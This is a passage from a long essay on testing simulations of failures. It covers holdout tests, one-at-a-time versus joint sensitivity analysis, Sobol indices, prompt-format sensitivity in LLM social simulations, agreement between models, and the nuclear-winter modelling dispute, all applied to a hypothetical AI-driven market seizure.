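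Nine months later, in *In and out of lockdown*, Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues (2021) asked how much of their success had been luck. They combined six versions of the initial shock with five rules for production and ran all 30 combinations. In two of them, the economy shrank by about half. The other 28 missed the true figure by up to roughly 10 percentage points in either direction. If those errors were spread evenly, a modeller who picked one of the 28 at random would have had about a 6% chance (1.2/20) of coming within 0.6 points, so the forecast was a demanding test of the model as a whole.

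It was a weaker test of the individual assumptions. A severe shock with flexible production can give the same total as a mild shock with rigid production, so two errors could have cancelled out. This seems to have happened to some extent, because with better data on stocks and a few small corrections, the same choice of shock and production rule missed by 2.5 points instead of 0.6. The successful version also used a list of essential industries drawn up by the Italian government. Pichler and colleagues think the list worked because many British firms closed voluntarily, which a literal reading of the British rules would have missed.

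Results for single industries are harder to get right by accident. In the version the researchers studied most closely, the model predicted that car production would fall to 63% of its normal level, when it actually fell to just above 20%, and that air transport would fall to about 50%, when it fell to 3%. But the model did reproduce a difference that was far from obvious, between public administration and "other science", an industry that covers various professional and technical services. Both suffered very small direct shocks, but public administration hardly shrank, while other science fell to about 75% of its normal output because its business customers stopped buying. This is good evidence for the model's account of how losses spread from one industry to another.

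The invented team could copy much of this by measuring the parts separately, publishing a numerical forecast before the data arrive, and predicting many smaller results along with the main one. But the economists had a great advantage because the lockdown had already begun when they made their forecast, so they only had to work out how its effects would spread. The team has to predict the AI share at which the market's behaviour would change, and an error there would be much harder to notice in advance.

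### How a substitute test goes wrong

Holding data back doesn't test a simulator against the real world if the simulator produced all of the data. Suppose the invented team runs its simulated market 10,000 times, trains a program on 8,000 of the runs to give early warning of a seizure, and finds that the program is right in 95% of the other 2,000. The 95% measures how well the program predicts the simulator. If the simulator has no lenders, none of the 10,000 runs includes them, so the 95% doesn't measure how well the program would predict a crash that begins with a bank.

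A milder version of this problem affects the pricing research. Frick kept the equation that Calvano and colleagues had used for how customers choose between products, and so did Fish and colleagues. Their results cover only that one market, though they show that several kinds of seller can reach high prices in it.

The most common temptation is to retune the simulation after a wrong prediction. Say the team predicts that 60% of AI agents will stop buying in a near-miss, and only 20% do. The team then makes the simulated agents less likely to stop buying, runs the simulation again and gets 20%. The new setting may well be better, but the team has now used the near-miss for calibration and needs a different event to test the revised model. A regulator should ask for the original prediction and a record of every change since. Pichler and colleagues refused to search for the settings that best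 fitted the lockdown because they thought that relying on a single real case would lead to overfitting.

Teams can also choose their analogues in hindsight. The flash crash of 2010 seems to support a theory of market seizures strongly, partly because people remember it. Suppose six foreign exchanges with a high AI share have each had a sale of the relevant size, and trading froze on two of them. A report on only those two would be accurate but badly misleading. The team should first fix its conditions, such as an AI share above 15% and a sale above a stated size, and then count every case that meets them, including those where trading didn't freeze. Ideally, whoever picks the cases shouldn't know how they ended.

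The hardest problem to avoid is a mechanism that is absent at small scale, so limited deployment works best if the effect grows steadily. Suppose that after any fall in price, AI agents sell enough to cause a further fall. Suppose also that the ratio of each fall to the one before it, the loop gain, is proportional to the AI share and reaches 1 at a share of 40%. The total fall is then the first fall divided by (1 − gain). An initial fall of 3% would grow to 3.4% at an AI share of 5%, 4% at 10% and 6% at 20%. The team could publish these figures before the pilot. If lenders were the real cause, the total should hardly change with the AI share, so the pilot would be a useful test if it included enough large sales to tell 3.4% from 4%.

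The pilot would show nothing if the agents keep buying until the price has dropped 10% and then all stop, because the price would never drop that far while agents are a small share of traders. Small experiments can even mislead. If Keppo and colleagues had stopped at three sellers, they would have concluded that extra sellers push prices up, but prices were lower with four or five sellers than with two. The team could instead shrink the whole market, so that 20 AI agents make up 40% of the traders on a laboratory exchange. That would reproduce the right share, but the team would still need evidence that 20 agents react to one another as 400 would.

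## Finding which assumptions the failure depends on

Even if the invented simulation does well in these tests, it will still contain assumptions that nobody has measured, such as how many bargain hunters would buy during a crash. Some of these assumptions hardly affect the result, while others determine whether the market seizes up at all. Sensitivity analysis separates the two by measuring how much a model's result changes when its assumptions change. In *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) complain that most scientists treat sensitivity analysis as the same thing as uncertainty analysis, which measures only how uncertain the result is.

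### The procedure

A full analysis has five steps:

1. List the assumptions.
2. Give each one a defensible range, and record where the range came from.
3. Run the simulation at many combinations of values, changing all the assumptions together.
4. Work out how much of the variation in the result comes from each assumption and how much from combinations.
5. Map the combinations that produce the failure.

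The list of assumptions to vary should include mechanisms as well as numbers. Costa and colleagues point out that sensitivity analysis usually varies the parameters of one fixed representation, although modellers could often have represented the same process in several defensible ways. The invented team can add a switch to its program that adds lenders to the market or removes them, and vary it along with the other assumptions.

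In *From Model-Based Screening to Data-Driven Surrogates*, Saves, Mastio and colleagues (2026) carried out the whole procedure on a toy ecosystem in which foxes hunt bandicoots, bandicoots eat grass and people hunt both animals. They set a range for each of 13 inputs and drew 650 combinations by Latin hypercube sampling, which divides every range into equal slices and uses each slice once. They ran each combination five times with different random events. Foxes and bandicoots both died out in 60% of the runs, and both survived in only 13%.

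A simple statistical model, in which each input adds a separate effect, explained just 43% of the variation. The share of grassland open to hunting explained the most, about 26%. To map the extinctions, the researchers fitted a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no splits that sorts runs by outcome. The tree first split the runs by whether hunting zones covered more than about 31% of the grassland. Above that level, a hunting quota of more than 18% for bandicoots usually led to total extinction. Below that level, the outcome depended more on how much energy bandicoots got from eating. Saves and colleagues then sampled new input combinations from the region where the outcome was still in doubt and ran each one 20 times.

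The hypothetical market team could do the same and check whether the tree splits first on the AI share, and whether that split is near 40%.

### Why changing one assumption at a time misleads

Many modellers skip the joint sampling. They set every input to its best estimate, move one input up and down, put it back and move the next. This can miss everything that matters. Take a model with two inputs:

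Y = X₁ × X₂

Suppose X₁ and X₂ are independent, each is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, and the best estimate of both is 0. Y ranges from −1 to 1 when both inputs move, but stays at 0 when either moves while the other is held at 0. A modeller who moved only one input at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

The problem gets worse as the number of inputs grows. With three inputs, the possible combinations fill a cube. The points a modeller can reach from the centre by changing one input all lie inside the largest sphere that fits in the cube, which takes up about half of the space. With ten inputs, according to Saltelli and colleagues, the equivalent sphere takes up less than 0.25% of the space. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* uses this kind of geometry to argue against changing one input at a time, which it calls the most popular method in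 the literature. In the journal version of their review, Saltelli and colleagues (2019) found that 42% of the highly cited papers they examined did not explore the inputs properly.

Modellers often vary one input at a time because any change in the result must then come from that input. Programs also crash more often when many inputs change at once, though Saltelli and colleagues count this as an advantage of joint sampling because it exposes bugs. They also suspect a less respectable motive, which is that an honest analysis may show that a policy could bring either large gains or large losses, and the person paying for the study may not want to hear that.

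### Morris screening and Sobol indices

In 1991 the statistician Max Morris proposed a cheap improvement, which is to change one input at a time but from many different starting points. At each one, the modeller calculates an elementary effect, the change in the result divided by the change in the input. For a step of size Δ in X₁, the example gives

[(X₁ + Δ)X₂ − X₁X₂] / Δ = X₂.

The effect of X₁ therefore equals X₂. Over many starting points it averages 0, because positive and negative effects cancel. Its average size, ignoring the sign, is 0.5, which shows that X₁ does matter. Its standard deviation is about 0.58, which is large enough to show that the effect depends on the starting point. In general, a large standard deviation can mean either an interaction with another input or a curved response to X₁ itself, and Morris's method cannot distinguish between them.

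Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, can. They divide up the variance of the result. The first-order index of X₁ is

S₁ = Var(E[Y | X₁]) / Var(Y),

the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if somebody told the modeller the true value of X₁. The total index is

T₁ = E[Var(Y | all inputs except X₁)] / Var(Y),

the share that would remain, on average, if somebody told the modeller everything except X₁.

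In the example, each input has a variance of 1/3, so Y has a variance of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. Learning X₁ leaves the expected value of Y at X₁ × 0 = 0, so S₁ = 0. Learning X₂ instead leaves a variance of X₂²/3, which averages 1/9, so T₁ = 1. By symmetry, S₂ = 0 and T₂ = 1. An input's total index minus its first-order index is the share of the variance that comes from its interactions, which here is all of it. The total indices add up to 2 because they count the same interaction once for each input, as *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with dependent inputs* (2018) notes about total indices in general.

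A modeller can therefore ignore an input only if its total index is close to zero. A first-order index of zero proves nothing.

Sobol indices require many simulation runs. *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025) gives the usual number as N(d + 2), where d is the number of inputs and N is between hundreds and thousands. With ten inputs and N = 1,000, the invented team would need 12,000 runs. If each run has 400 AI traders making 50 decisions each, that is 240 million calls to a language model. Morris screening of the same inputs from 20 starting points needs 20 × 11 = 220 runs. A sensible team would screen first, drop the inputs that have no effect and calculate Sobol indices for the rest, perhaps with an emulator in place of the full simulation.

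The indices in this simple form also assume that the inputs are independent, but assumptions about a market are often related. For example, AI agents that are quick to sell together may also be quick to buy back together. If so, a sample that combines fast selling with slow buying would include markets that could not exist.

### Loop gain and thresholds

Interactions matter most near a threshold. With a loop gain of k, an initial fall in price of 1% leads to another of k%, then k²%, and so on, for a total of

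1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k)

as long as k is below 1. If k is 1 or more, the rounds never shrink, and the price keeps falling until something outside the formula stops it, such as the exchange suspending trading.

A small error in k matters more as k approaches 1. At k = 0.5, the market multiplies the initial fall by 2, and if the true value is 0.55, it multiplies the fall by 2.2. At k = 0.9 the amplification is 10, but if the true value is 0.95, it is 20, and if the true value is 1, the market collapses. Measurements that are good enough to describe a calm market can therefore be useless for estimating how close it is to collapse.

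Suppose the loop gain in the invented market is

k = a × r × (1 − b),

where a is the AI share of trading and b is the fraction of the AI agents' selling that bargain hunters absorb. The reaction strength r is the further fall, in percentage points, that would follow a 1% fall if AI agents did all the trading and nobody stepped in to buy. The team's best estimates are r = 5 and b = 50%, so k reaches 1 at an AI share of 40%. But r could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 7, and b anywhere from 30% to 70%.

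| Reaction strength r | Selling absorbed b | AI share at which the market seizes up |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 40% |
| 7 | 50% | 29% |
| 3 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 30% | 29% |
| 5 | 70% | 67% |
| 7 | 30% | 20% |
| 3 | 70% | Never |

The threshold ranges from 29% to 67% when one assumption is changed at a time. Changing both together puts it anywhere from 20% upwards, and in a few cases the market never seizes up. At an AI share of 25%, a team that changed one assumption at a time would find no seizures. If it spread its runs evenly over both ranges, it would find them in about 5.5% of the combinations, all where agents react strongly and bargain hunters are scarce.

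The attribution also depends on which result the team chooses to explain. For the loop gain, r and b each account for about 49% of the variance, and their interaction accounts for less than 3%. For whether the same market seizes up at a 25% share, r and b each account for 18%, and their interaction accounts for 65%.

A sensitivity index applies only to the output it was calculated for. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) simulates how AI-generated material contaminates the data used to train later AI models, treating the contamination as an infection. Its indices measure how six parameters affect R₀, the number of new cases that each case causes. The first-order indices add up to 0.95, so interactions between the parameters have little effect on R₀. But an infection takes off only if R₀ is above 1, and the same parameters might interact much more strongly in determining whether contamination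 spreads at all.

### The CovidSim epidemic model

Epidemiologists at Imperial College London built CovidSim to simulate individual people who meet at home, school and work. In March 2020 its results helped shift the UK government towards suppressing COVID-19. A year later, Wouter Edeling, Peter Coveney and their colleagues published an analysis of how much the model's predictions depended on its inputs.

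The program had 940 parameters, far too many to vary together. Many were irrelevant, such as those for vaccines that did not yet exist. With advice from the Imperial team, the researchers chose 60 to vary in exploratory rounds and kept 19 for the final round. They gave each a range based on data or expert opinion and treated every value in it as equally likely. They ran the program about 3,000 times for each of two scenarios, using a method that adds more runs for the inputs found to matter. Both scenarios combined isolation of the sick, household quarantine, social distancing and the closure of schools and universities. Distancing and closures began when new intensive-care cases passed 60 a week in the stricter scenario and 400 a week in the looser one, where the virus was also slightly more infectious.

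Three inputs had the most influence on the predicted number of deaths: how long people carry the virus before they become infectious, how much social distancing reduces contacts, and how soon the isolation of cases begins. Together they accounted for about half of the variance in the stricter scenario and two-thirds in the looser one. Interactions among the 19 inputs accounted for no more than about 10–20%.

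The program also magnified the uncertainty in its inputs. On average, an input's standard deviation was 19.5% of its mean. For predicted deaths, the standard deviation was 61% of the mean in the stricter scenario, about three times as much, and 39% in the looser one, about twice as much. Imperial originally predicted 8,700 deaths in the stricter scenario. The average over the plausible inputs was almost double that, and a few combinations of inputs gave five or six times the original prediction.

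Even these wide ranges did not cover what happened. Actual UK deaths rose earlier than the simulated ones in both scenarios, and the stricter scenario clearly underestimated them. Varying 19 numbers could not correct for an epidemic that started earlier than the model assumed, or for anything the model left out. Such omissions are a source of structural uncertainty, which is doubt about a model's mechanisms and equations rather than its numbers. One way to examine it is to compare whole models.

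The Imperial report's main message was that doing nothing would be disastrous and that the country would need several measures at once. A prediction can be wrong by a factor of six without overturning that message, so an error of that size does not show that CovidSim misled the government. But Edeling and his colleagues analysed only scenarios with all the measures in place, so they did not test how those scenarios compared with taking fewer measures or none.

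### The same instructions in a different format

In simulations built on language models, the wording and layout of the prompts are also inputs, though no list of parameters includes them. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests how much they matter using a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each of ten rounds, two players choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 points and the other gets none.

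The researchers told every agent that it was strategic and wanted the highest payoff. They varied only the format of this description, writing it as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table, and ran each version 30 times. When two agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 played each other, their cooperation rate was 76 percentage points lower with the bulleted list than with the paragraph. The same change shifted the rate by about 77 points for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2, so testing only DeepSeek would have made the simulation look robust.

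*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, an October follow-up by the same researchers, examined how much of this came from the interaction between agents. Against opponents that followed fixed rules, such as always defecting or copying the other player's last move, the change of format moved GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by an average of 27 points. When two GPT-5.2 agents played each other, the rate moved by 75 points, from 98% to 23%. Claude and Gemini were also more sensitive to the format when they played themselves, while DeepSeek was less sensitive. Tests of single agents can therefore understate or overstate how fragile a group will be.

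The May paper's second case study simulated a social network in which 100 agents with fixed opinions on whether governments should regulate AI posted, reposted and replied for 15 rounds. The researchers counted an echo chamber as forming when more than half of the interactions were between agents on the same side. With GPT-5.2, that share rose from 46% to 54%, past the threshold, when connected agents in the starting network agreed slightly more often. Giving the best-connected positions to supporters of regulation instead of opponents raised it from 69% to 76%, which strengthened the echo chamber, but one formed in both cases.

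Some results did not replicate in the follow-up. In May, showing GPT-5.2 agents more posts per round strengthened the echo chamber, while making more agents active in each round had no significant effect. In October, making more agents active strengthened it, and showing them more posts had no significant effect. A sensitivity analysis is itself a set of simulation results, so it needs repeating too.

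To organise such tests, Ye and colleagues propose a checklist of eight design choices, such as the language model and the agents' memory, and five choices of presentation, such as format and word order. The team using it fills in an audit card:

1. State the claim.
2. Choose which assumptions to change, and say whether each is relevant to the claim.
3. Fix the alternatives, the number of runs and the criteria for success before seeing any results.
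4. Report how large the effects are, not only whether they are statistically significant.
5. Classify the claim as robust, limited in scope, sensitive to implementation or inconclusive.

Relevance matters because a good model should be sensitive to some assumptions. Who is connected to whom ought to affect an echo chamber, so the finding about connections limits the scope of the claim without discrediting it. But a claim about human cooperation fails if it depends on bullet points, which ought not to affect whether people cooperate. When a test finds no effect, Ye and colleagues say only that they detected none in the range they tried.

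Some changes of wording are less disruptive. Williams and Hosseinichimeh (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity of Generative Agents*, simulated an epidemic in which 100 agents decided each day whether to stay at home. Changing "know about" the virus to "aware of" it in the prompt made no significant difference, and neither did changing the agents' names. But agents told that they "learn" about the virus were more cautious than those told that they "know" about it. The study ran each version five times, so it could easily have missed small effects. Still, the results suggest that nobody can reliably guess in advance which words matter.

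### When a fragile result still matters

A critic could use such findings to argue that the market seizure in the invented simulation is an artefact of extreme assumptions, since it occurs in only 5.5% of the combinations at an AI share of 25%.

The 5.5% is a share of simulated runs, not a probability, and it changes when the team's ranges do. If the team lowered the minimum r from 3 to 1, the figure would fall to 3.7%, even though the same combinations would be dangerous. Saltelli and colleagues warn that modellers may "massage" the uncertainty in their inputs to get a more convenient answer, and they want analysts of politically sensitive models to check for ranges that are suspiciously narrow or wide. A simulated failure needs both checks, because narrow ranges can exclude it and overly wide ones can make it look rare.

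The real market may also be in the dangerous corner, or moving toward it. If trading firms all switched to the same language model, r would rise, and combinations of r and b that look extreme today would become ordinary. r and b may also be correlated. If bargain hunters tend to stay away when AI agents are selling hard, the corner is more likely than it appears when r and b are sampled independently.

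However, a simulation with enough adjustable assumptions will fail under some combination of them. A team that searches for a collapse by varying 20 assumptions will probably find one, so the regulator should want evidence that each value is realistic and that all the values could occur at once. The regulator can dismiss a seizure that appears only when every trader sees the price at the same instant if the actual exchange processes orders one by one.

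How much fragility matters depends on the claim. A result that appears only under a narrow set of defensible assumptions can still support the claim that a seizure is possible. It may also strengthen the claim about the mechanism if the seizures appear only where AI agents react strongly, as the team's explanation implies. But it cannot support a forecast that the market will seize up at 40%. Costa and colleagues similarly sort a model's conclusions into those that are robust, those that hold only under disputed assumptions, and those too fragile for their purpose.

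Suppose a simulated market seizure disappears when the team rewrites a paragraph of the prompt as bullet points. If the language model stands in for a person, the seizure is an artefact. If it represents a deployed AI trader, the sensitivity may be a real property of the market, because firms will also write their instructions in different formats. It would be worrying if the market's stability could depend on the layout of a popular template.

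The team can also use a fragile result to decide what to measure next, even if the regulator would prefer a policy that works under most of the combinations. The team could show deployed agents the same falls in price and record how much they sell. If the measured r was below 5, the formula would rule out a seizure at an AI share of 25% for any plausible number of bargain hunters. If it was between 6 and 7, the market would seize up in 21% of the remaining combinations.

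## Weighing disagreement between models

Sensitivity analysis of one simulation doesn't change its basic design, so modellers test whether the design itself produces the failure by comparing simulations built by different people in different ways. If ten teams simulate the invented market and all find that it seizes up once the AI share is high enough, either the market is fragile or every team has made the same mistake.

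### When agreement counts as evidence

The biologist Richard Levins made the best-known case for trusting agreement between models in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966). He started from the fact that every usable model contains false simplifications, so a result may come from those simplifications rather than from the biology. He proposed studying a problem with several models that share one biological assumption but simplify everything else differently, a method now known as robustness analysis. "Our truth is the intersection of independent lies," he wrote. If the models lead to similar results, Levins called the result a robust theorem.

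One of Richard Levins's robust theorems is that species in an uncertain environment evolve to cope with a wide range of conditions. He derived it from a model with two kinds of environment, a model with a continuous range of environments, and a model with a simple genetic mechanism.

He contrasted this with the claim that populations able to grow fast will be smaller on average. A standard growth equation supports the claim, because such populations also crash faster when they outgrow their environment. But adding predators to the equation can reverse the result. If the growth rate is g, the environment can support K animals, and predators kill a fraction p in each period, the population settles at K(1 − p/g). With K = 1,000 and p = 0.1, it settles at 500 animals when g is 0.2 and 800 when g is 0.5, so the faster-growing population is larger.

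In 1993 the biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober objected that agreement between models is not evidence about the world. If we know one of the models is true, any result they all share must be true. But if every model is false, or nobody knows whether any is true, they may agree only because they share a false assumption. For example, ten market simulations that leave out the exchange's power to suspend trading would all exaggerate how long a seizure lasts.

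Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, replied that this missed the structure of his argument. Each model combines a shared core, C, with a variable part (V₁, V₂ and so on). If C implies a result R when combined with every admissible variable part, then C alone implies R. Scientists use observation to choose the core and the plausible alternatives, and again to test the predictions.

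The logic is sound, but the conclusion then depends on whether C is true. In the market simulations, C might be that AI agents sell heavily when prices fall and few other traders want to buy. Ten models could establish that a seizure follows from this, but not that real agents sell heavily.

The philosopher Michael Weisberg accepts that limit. In *Robustness Analysis* (2006), he treats the method's result as a conditional claim: if a real system has the common structure, then, other things being equal, it will show the common result. His main example is the Volterra principle, that a poison that kills both predators and prey will leave prey making up a larger share of the survivors. Many different predator–prey models agree on this. Someone would still have to observe a particular orchard to find out whether its insects and their predators have the common structure.

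Lloyd (2014), in *Model robustness as a confirmatory virtue*, goes further and argues that agreement between models can itself add support, provided that the models match something scientists have observed and that independent evidence supports the assumptions that vary between them. She points to 14 climate models that all reproduced the warming of the late twentieth century, in 58 simulations. The models differed in many details but shared an account of how greenhouse gases trap heat, and Lloyd takes their joint success as support for that account. She applies this argument to the causes of past warming and treats how far to trust forecasts as a separate question. The market teams have no real seizure to match yet, though they could try to match smaller effects, such as how far prices dip when a few AI agents stop buying.

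The philosopher Jonah Schupbach proposes the test I think a regulator would find most practical, which is whether each new model can rule out a rival explanation for the agreement. His example is Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in water. Robert Brown saw it in pollen, so the explanation could have been that living matter moves by itself. Experiments with inorganic particles ruled that out, even though they differed from Brown's in little else. Similarly, if a critic suspects that the invented market seizes up only because the program has everyone trade at the same instant, the most useful second model may be a near copy in which traders take turns. Nine more simulations by unrelated teams would be less useful if they all kept simultaneous trading.

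### Ten models that count as two

Shared errors limit the benefit of averaging models, just as they did for the 1,000 agents with correlated errors. If N models have errors of the same typical size, and the average correlation between any two models' errors is r, averaging them helps only as much as averaging

N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

independent ones. Ten models with a correlation of 0.5 count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8. Recruiting more teams hardly helps, because at that correlation even a thousand models would count as slightly fewer than two.

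Climate models are the best-studied case. Laboratories often build a new model from another laboratory's code, and Lloyd acknowledges that many models are variants of others. In 2011 Christopher Pennell and Thomas Reichler compared the errors of 24 climate models and estimated that the set was equivalent to between 7.5 and 9 independent models. Under the formula above, an average correlation of only 0.09 would reduce 24 models to the equivalent of eight. In 2023 Peter Kuma and two colleagues traced the ancestry of 167 models through the published literature and sorted them into 12 main families.

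Climate scientists can estimate these correlations because they can compare each model with today's climate. Nobody knows the error in a simulated market seizure, so a regulator would instead have to check whether the models share code, price data, or the language model that plays the traders. Comparing the ten results with one another can't replace this check, because the results could vary widely, and so look independent, even if all ten teams left out lenders.

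### Nuclear winter from 1983 to 1991

Researchers have long disputed simulations of nuclear winter, a catastrophe that has never happened. The theory is that nuclear explosions would set cities on fire, and soot from the fires would block sunlight and cool the Earth. The cooling depends largely on how high the soot rises, because rain soon removes it from the lower atmosphere, but it can last for years in the stratosphere, above the weather.

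In 1983 Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan published the study that made nuclear winter famous. In their main scenario, a war with 5,000 megatons of explosions and 225 million tonnes of smoke, average land temperatures fell from about 13°C to about −23°C. But they had modelled a single column of air above dry land, with no winds or oceans. They estimated that heat from the oceans might reduce the cooling by about 30% in the middle of continents and 70% on the coasts.

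In 1986, Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider reported milder results from a three-dimensional model that included winds, rain and the warmth of the oceans. With a comparable amount of smoke, summer temperatures on land in the northern mid-latitudes fell by roughly 10–15°C. They thought this was more like autumn than winter and considered a global apocalypse very unlikely, though such cooling could still ruin harvests. Much of the gap between the two results came from features that the 1983 team knew it had left out, so the results were easier to reconcile than they seemed in the public argument.

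The next test came from the Kuwaiti oil fires of 1991. That January, when Iraqi forces were threatening to burn the wells, Sagan warned that the smoke might rise high enough to disrupt farming in much of South Asia. The Iraqis set more than 600 wells on fire. The sky near the Persian Gulf went dark at noon and temperatures there dropped by 4–6°C, but little smoke reached the stratosphere, and it did not disrupt Asian farming. Sagan later included the forecast among his mistakes.

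The Kuwait oil fires count against Sagan's confidence about how high smoke would rise, and critics still cite them against the whole theory. But hundreds of separate well fires scattered across a desert do not heat the air as one burning city centre would, so the smoke might have stayed low in Kuwait even if the theory was right about cities.

### The same war with different soot

Modelling revived in 2007, when Alan Robock and his colleagues used a modern climate model that covered the upper atmosphere and the oceans and could simulate a full decade. They found that sunlight warmed the soot, which heated the air around it and rose further into the stratosphere. With 150 million tonnes of soot, from a war between the United States and Russia, the world cooled by 7–8°C. With 5 million tonnes, from a war between India and Pakistan, it cooled by about 1.25°C. (These figures are for soot alone,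 while the 1983 figure was for all smoke.)

Other groups got broadly similar results. Rutgers University's *Climate Impacts of 5 Tg Black Carbon Injections In the Published Literature* lists seven studies, published between 2007 and 2019, that simulated the same 5 million tonnes of soot in the atmosphere over India and Pakistan. Five of the seven used versions of an atmosphere model from one American research centre, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be from seven independent models. More importantly, the researchers supplied the soot as an input, so the agreement was evidence about what 5 million tonnes of soot at that height would do, but not that a war would put it there.

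A group at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons, challenged that assumption. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues (2018) simulated the fires as well as the climate. They used the same climate model as a 2014 study by Michael Mills and three colleagues, and considered the same war, in which each side explodes 50 bombs about the size of the Hiroshima bomb. Hess (2020) compares the two studies in detail in *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan*.

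| | Mills's group | Los Alamos group |
|---|---|---|
| Soot | 5 million tonnes | 3.7 million tonnes |
| Starting height | About 9–13.5 km | Mostly below 12 km |
| Type of fire | Firestorm, in which many fires merge into one column | Mass fire without a firestorm |
| Target | Dense cities in India and Pakistan | A generic suburb of Atlanta |
| Time for soot to fall to 37% of its initial mass | 8.4 years | 4.2 years |
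| Result | Coldest average surface temperatures in 1,000 years | Small effects, mostly within five years |

The Los Alamos group then reran the climate model with the soot that Mills's group had used, and got the severe, long-lasting cooling that earlier studies had found. (The 8.4 years in the table comes from this run.) This was the most informative step in the dispute, because it showed that the disagreement came from the soot and not from the climate model. The main difference was the height of the soot.

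The two soot totals are also similar despite resting on very different assumptions. Mills's group assumed a lot of fuel, only a small part of which became soot. The Los Alamos group assumed much less fuel but turned all of its carbon into soot, which the group later estimated had overstated the amount by a factor of 10 to 100. Correcting for this would reduce its total to between about 0.04 and 0.4 million tonnes.

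Robock and two colleagues replied that the simulated Los Alamos fire had too little to burn. According to Hess, a firestorm needs at least 4 grams of fuel per square centimetre. Robock's group calculated that the Los Alamos simulation had 0.91 grams across its whole area and only 0.14 in the target zone, while estimates for the top 50 urban targets in India and Pakistan ranged from 12.6 to 94.5. They also objected that the simulation covered only 40 minutes of burning, whereas the wartime firestorms lasted for hours. Their other objection was that it left out the clouds that large fires create. Water condensing in these clouds releases heat, which can carry smoke higher.

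Reisner, Koo and colleagues (2019), in *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*, ran the fire again with more fuel. Hess reports that raising the fuel load from 1 gram to 4 roughly doubled the soot, and that raising it to 72 multiplied the soot by only about six, apparently because the fire ran short of oxygen. The group agreed it had not produced a firestorm, but argued that one was unlikely in cities built mostly of concrete, where collapsed buildings would smother the flames. It defended the short simulation by arguing that most of the soot able to reach the upper atmosphere comes from the early burning. It conceded that the heat from clouds needed more research, though rain from the same clouds might wash out more soot than Mills's group had allowed for.

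A third group, Wagman and colleagues (2020), got both answers from one set of models in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*. They found no global effect when the fires burned 1 gram of fuel per square centimetre. When a hundred simultaneous firestorms burned 16 grams per square centimetre, soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the surface, but the effect on sunlight lasted about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier simulations. The amount of fuel that burns is therefore probably the most important input. Measuring how much fuel a city contains would not resolve the disagreement, though, because the groups also disagree about how much of it would burn.

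### Smoke from forests, and the 2025 review

Wildfires have provided better observations than the Kuwait oil fires did. In 2017, fires in British Columbia created storm clouds that carried smoke up to about 12 km. Pengfei Yu and colleagues reported in 2019 that the smoke then rose to 23 km within two months as sunlight warmed its soot, and that satellites could detect it for more than eight months. The rise confirmed the self-lifting that Robock's group had simulated in 2007. But the smoke lasted 40% less time than a standard model predicted, because chemical reactions destroyed some of it.

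The fires also showed that clouds can lift smoke into the stratosphere, which makes it harder to defend leaving clouds out of the Los Alamos simulation. The observations are strong evidence about what soot does once it is high up, but much weaker evidence about whether a burning city would get it there, because forests contain no concrete or rubble.

The same question applies to larger wars. In a 2019 simulation of a war between the United States and Russia, covered by Eos, a magazine of the American Geophysical Union, temperatures fell by nearly 10°C within two or three years. Its results agreed well with those of the 2007 study, but both started with 150 million tonnes of soot. Jon Reisner of Los Alamos told Eos that the effect of a nuclear war on the climate was still unresolved.

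In June 2025, the National Academies published *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, an independent review requested by the US Congress. It sets out four scenarios, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads, but does not estimate the cooling from any of them because the committee did no modelling of its own. The committee identified fires and their emissions as one of the most uncertain parts of the chain from explosion to famine. Researchers know little about how much fuel modern cities contain, how rubble burns or how much of the soot would wash out in rain. After the review came out, Ross's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (2025) still described scientists as divided.

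Forty years of work have narrowed the argument, though researchers still don't agree on a forecast. In the 1980s they disagreed partly about oceans and winds. Now they disagree mostly about what happens in the first few hours above a burning city, and they can investigate some of that with building surveys and fire experiments.

### Tracing a disagreement to its source

The National Academies committee wants researchers to organise a series of model intercomparison projects, in which several groups run their models on the same inputs and compare the results. Each stage, from the fires to the climate, would have its own project and pass a range of standard inputs to the next. That way, an error about fires would not get mixed up with an error about oceans. Together with the 2018 dispute, this suggests a procedure for any two models that disagree about a failure:

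1. Run both on a common scenario.
2. Exchange their components one at a time.
3. Find the assumption that accounts for most of the difference.
4. Measure it in the real world.

The first step matters because groups often answer different questions without noticing. The National Academies committee found earlier studies of nuclear war hard to compare because the studies assumed different wars and used different methods.

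Suppose a second invented team simulates the regulator's market and puts the threshold for a seizure at an AI share of 83%, against the first team's 40%. Both use the loop-gain formula from the sensitivity analysis. The first team assumes a reaction strength of 5 and bargain hunters who absorb 50% of the AI agents' selling. The second assumes a reaction strength of 3 and bargain hunters who absorb 60%. Exchanging the parts gives four thresholds:

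| | First team's bargain hunters | Second team's bargain hunters |
|---|---|---|
| First team's AI agents | 40% | 50% |
| Second team's AI agents | 67% | 83% |

Replacing the first team's AI agents raises its threshold by 27 percentage points, while replacing its bargain hunters raises it by only 10. The regulator should therefore first fund an experiment on how strongly deployed agents react to a fall in price.

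Swapping parts between real simulations is harder. One may update prices every second and the other every day, so the first team's agents do not fit into the second team's market. Even when the parts fit, agents tuned to one market may behave absurdly in another. Swapping also cannot reveal an assumption that both teams share, so if neither simulation has lenders, all four thresholds could be wrong.

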